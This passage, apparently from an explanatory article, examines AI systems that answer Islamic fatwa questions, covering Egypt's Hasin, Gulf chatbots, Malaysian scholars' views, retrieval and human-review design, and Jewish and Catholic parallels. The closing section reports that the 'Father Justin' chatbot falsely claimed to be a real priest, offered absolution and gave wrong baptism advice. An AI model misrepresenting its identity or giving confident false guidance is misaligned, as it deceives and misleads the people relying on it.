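Dar Al-Ifta forbids people to rely on AI for fatwas but also offers them Hasin. Ayyad says Hasin helps people reach religious knowledge and does not replace muftis, according to a 25 November report from the site Akhbar Misr al-Oruba. The two positions are consistent if the software only finds a human mufti's fatwa and shows it to the user. They are harder to reconcile if it rewrites several fatwas into a new answer. Rabie says the app is meant to answer the public's questions about fatwas, and a user who asks the state's fatwa office whether she may do something, and reads that she may, will reasonably think she has its fatwa.

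On 1 December, Al-Shorouk reported that the secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs, a body attached to the ministry of religious endowments, had said AI tools are not an approved religious reference or a standard for judging what Islamic law requires. His statement denies the tools authority but doesn't forbid people to consult them. However, Hasin's full name includes the phrase "International Fatwa Reference". The two bodies agree if "reference" means the collection of human fatwas and the AI only searches it. A user who has heard both messages may still wonder whether Hasin is an exception to the secretary-general's statement.

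### Practice in other countries

Officials elsewhere have mostly built narrower systems. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department introduced Virtual Ifta, which Ahmad describes as an AI system that answers a fixed set of common questions by chat. The UAE Fatwa Council later added a chatbot that answers common questions from a fixed, authoritative collection. In Saudi Arabia, mobile "fatwa robots" in Mecca's Grand Mosque complex guide pilgrims in several languages and can connect them to a scholar by video call.

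The Gulf services let the public take answers from a machine, which Egypt's Fatwa 8784 appears to rule out. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the fatwa was a reply to someone using several AI applications whose answers no mufti had approved. If a department has approved every answer in a fixed set, the machine only has to recognise which question a person is asking, and a pilgrim who wants more can speak to a scholar.

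In Malaysia, the discussion has been about using AI to help scholars. Meerangani and colleagues, one of whom works at the mufti's office for the Federal Territories, explain that each state's mufti department issues fatwas after scholars deliberate together, while a federal department helps coordinate them. As of January 2026, they found little use of AI inside these bodies, which were mostly answering questions about technology, such as whether cryptocurrency is lawful. The researchers would let committees use AI to find texts and earlier fatwas, but they leave open whether a committee could ever cite an AI system's output as a source.

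For Meerangani and colleagues, the main safeguard is tabayyun, the Quranic duty to verify a report from an unreliable person before acting on it, to avoid harming someone unjustly. In practice, a committee member could use AI to find a passage but would have to check it in the book before relying on it. The stakes are higher in Malaysia than in most countries because a fatwa there can become binding law. Meerangani and colleagues also want any system adapted to the Shafi'i school, which predominates in Malaysia, since a model trained on texts from around the world might introduce other schools' positions without anyone noticing.

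Nurul Iman Mohd Zain, a lecturer in Islamic law, takes much the same position in *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, from Universiti Malaysia Kelantan. She permits AI only as an aid to scholars, because a fatwa requires insight and ethical judgment that "current AI systems are unable to replicate". As in Ayyad's fatwa, the word "current" allows for a different answer later. These are academics' views, not official Malaysian rulings.

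Indonesia's main council of scholars, the Indonesian Council of Ulama, has at least taken an interest in the Egyptian model. Youm7 reported on 3 November 2026 that Ayyad had presented Hasin to a senior delegation from the council. Egypt had proposed common rules in a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence" at a conference in Cairo in 2025. In *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ayyad (2025) summed up the conference's position as treating AI as an assistant to scholars rather than a replacement for them.

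Shi'i users need a different design. Ahmad mentions WisQu, a chatbot for Shi'i Muslims that draws on several works of Shi'i law. But a Twelver Shi'i layperson normally follows the rulings of one senior jurist, usually a living one. A system that combined several jurists' positions could give her an answer that her own jurist rejects, even if every source was Shi'i. The system would need her to name her jurist before it searched its sources.

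### How a question finds an old answer

An approved system usually connects a new question to something a scholar has already written. Suppose a man types, "I borrowed 10,000 pounds from a colleague and I'm giving him back 10,500. Is the extra 500 allowed?" He doesn't say whether he and his colleague agreed on the extra when he took the loan. If they did, it is interest and forbidden. If he is adding it freely as thanks, most jurists allow it.

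The system may first sort questions by subject, so that it can refuse some or send them to a person. A service might answer questions about prayer and fasting but send every question about divorce to a person. Such limits stop the system from answering where mistakes do most harm, as long as it recognises those cases. A woman who asks whether she may go on living in her husband's flat after what he said last night is asking about divorce without using the word. The loan question would easily get past the sorting because it looks like a simple question about money.

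The next step is retrieval. Many systems convert each stored fatwa into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They convert the new question in the same way and fetch the fatwas whose lists are closest to it. Having a real text to work from makes the system less likely to invent a ruling. But the search will return the closest fatwa even if the collection contains nothing on the subject, so developers can set a minimum similarity below which the system must report that it found nothing.

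That minimum would not help the borrower. Suppose the closest fatwa concerns a man who repaid his brother 10,000 pounds and added 500 in gratitude, and the mufti approved. The similarity is very high because the amounts and nearly all the words match, but that does not show whether the borrower's 500 was a gift. A fatwa forbidding an agreed extra payment may be almost as close. A larger collection doesn't solve this, because it adds more near matches along with the good ones.

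The system therefore needs a separate check on whether the old case and the new one are alike in every respect that affects the ruling. Ibn al-Salah forbade the man with a book or two to make this comparison. One way to build the check is to store each fatwa with its decisive facts. The entry about the brothers would record that nobody had agreed on the extra in advance. Before applying that fatwa, the system would have to ask the borrower, "Did you and your colleague agree on any repayment above the 10,000 when you took the loan?" If he said yes, it would have to discard the fatwa, however similar the wording.

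If a mufti needs fifteen minutes to record these facts for each fatwa, 400 common questions take 100 hours, which any office can manage. Ten million fatwas would take 2.5 million hours, or more than twelve years for a hundred muftis working 2,000 hours a year. An AI model could record the facts much faster, but it would then be deciding which facts matter, and that part of the work most needs a jurist. This is a strong argument for small collections like Dubai's, though they won't answer people with unusual problems.

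After choosing a fatwa, the system can show it as the mufti wrote it or write a new reply based on it. Showing the whole fatwa prevents the software from changing the ruling, and lets the borrower notice that the other man was giving his brother a present. But many people will skip to the last line, and some old fatwas are hard to follow. A new reply can be clearer and address the borrower directly, but it can also leave out a condition, for example by shortening "there is no harm in adding something, if you had not agreed on it" to "there is no harm in adding something".

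Either way, the system should cite its source, as Ayyad says Hasin does. A citation lets readers catch an invented ruling, but not the mistake about the loan, because that reply correctly reports a real fatwa. A link to Dar Al-Ifta's site might make the borrower less likely to wonder whether the fatwa applies to him. Seeing the condition beside the link would help him more.

A stored fatwa can also go out of date, so al-Qarafi's warning applies to approved archives too. A 1985 fatwa on what a husband must provide for his wife's household may reflect what families expected then. Each entry should at least carry its date and country. A mufti answering in person would give his present view, but an office that changes its position has to mark its old fatwas so that the software stops offering them.

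### Handing over and checking

When the software cannot answer a question, it can pass it to a person. The Saudi robots do this by video, so the scholar can ask the pilgrim for missing details. This works well for questions that the system flags as difficult. It fails when the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as it would about the loan, because nothing would trigger the handover. A button that lets the user ask for a mufti at any point helps somewhat, but the borrower has no reason to press it after receiving a clear answer that he likes.

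The scholar should also see the original conversation. If the software passes on only its own summary, such as "User asks about voluntary extra payment on a loan", the mistake is already in the summary, and the scholar will probably repeat it. Scholars also have to be available. Ahmad notes that in 2017 Al-Azhar tried out staffed kiosks in Cairo where passers-by could get quick guidance. That avoids the problem of matching altogether, but every conversation takes up a scholar's time. An automated service that refers one question in ten still needs enough scholars to answer that tenth, or frightened people will wait for days.

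Human review before release is the strongest safeguard if the reviewer can also question the person who asked. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a day. At two minutes each, a reviewer can check 240 replies in an eight-hour day, so the service needs about 42 reviewers. The reviewer who gets the borrower's question would see a sensible draft and a genuine fatwa that supports it. Two minutes is enough to notice a misquotation, but a tired reviewer who has approved the last fifty drafts may not think to ask whether the men agreed on the 500 pounds. If the service does not let him write back to the borrower, he can only approve the draft, add a condition or reject it.

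When a scholar signs the reply, however, someone has taken responsibility for it. Ayyad's lasting objection to AI fatwas is that the machine bears no responsibility. A signature on the stored text only partly meets that objection, because the mufti who approved the gift between brothers is responsible for what he wrote but never said that the colleague's 500 pounds were lawful.

Checking a sample of replies afterwards takes much less work. If 50 of the 10,000 daily replies rest on a bad match and reviewers read 200 chosen at random, they will come across one of the 50 on average. Within a week or two they might notice that questions about loans keep going wrong and correct the entry, but by then several hundred people would have had a wrong answer. Sampling is a good way to improve a system, but it does little to protect people who ask before an error is corrected.

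### A Jewish and a Catholic case

In Jewish law, a close counterpart to the fatwa is the responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a legal question. The Responsa Project at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, which began in the 1960s, lets scholars search more than 100,000 responsa by computer. A rabbi can find in seconds how earlier authorities treated a similar case, but he still has to judge whether it is similar and give the ruling in his own name. Because the software doesn't compose an answer, it doesn't obscure differences between cases, but an inexperienced rabbi can still miss them. The Talmud already contains a similar worry, that reciters "destroy the world" by deciding the law straight from the texts they have memorised.

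Catholic Answers, a California group that explains and defends Catholic teaching, went much further in April 2024 when it released a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared on screen as a priest in a clerical collar. It told users it was a real priest, gave one of them absolution after a confession, and advised another that parents could baptise a baby in Gatorade. In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve and baptism requires water. Within days the group removed the collar and the title and presented the character as Justin, a lay theologian.

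The change removed the claim to an office that no software can hold in the Catholic Church, but it did not by itself correct the advice about Gatorade. A layman may explain what baptism requires, but he must do so correctly. A family who trusted that advice from the theologian would have been no better off than one who trusted it from the priest.
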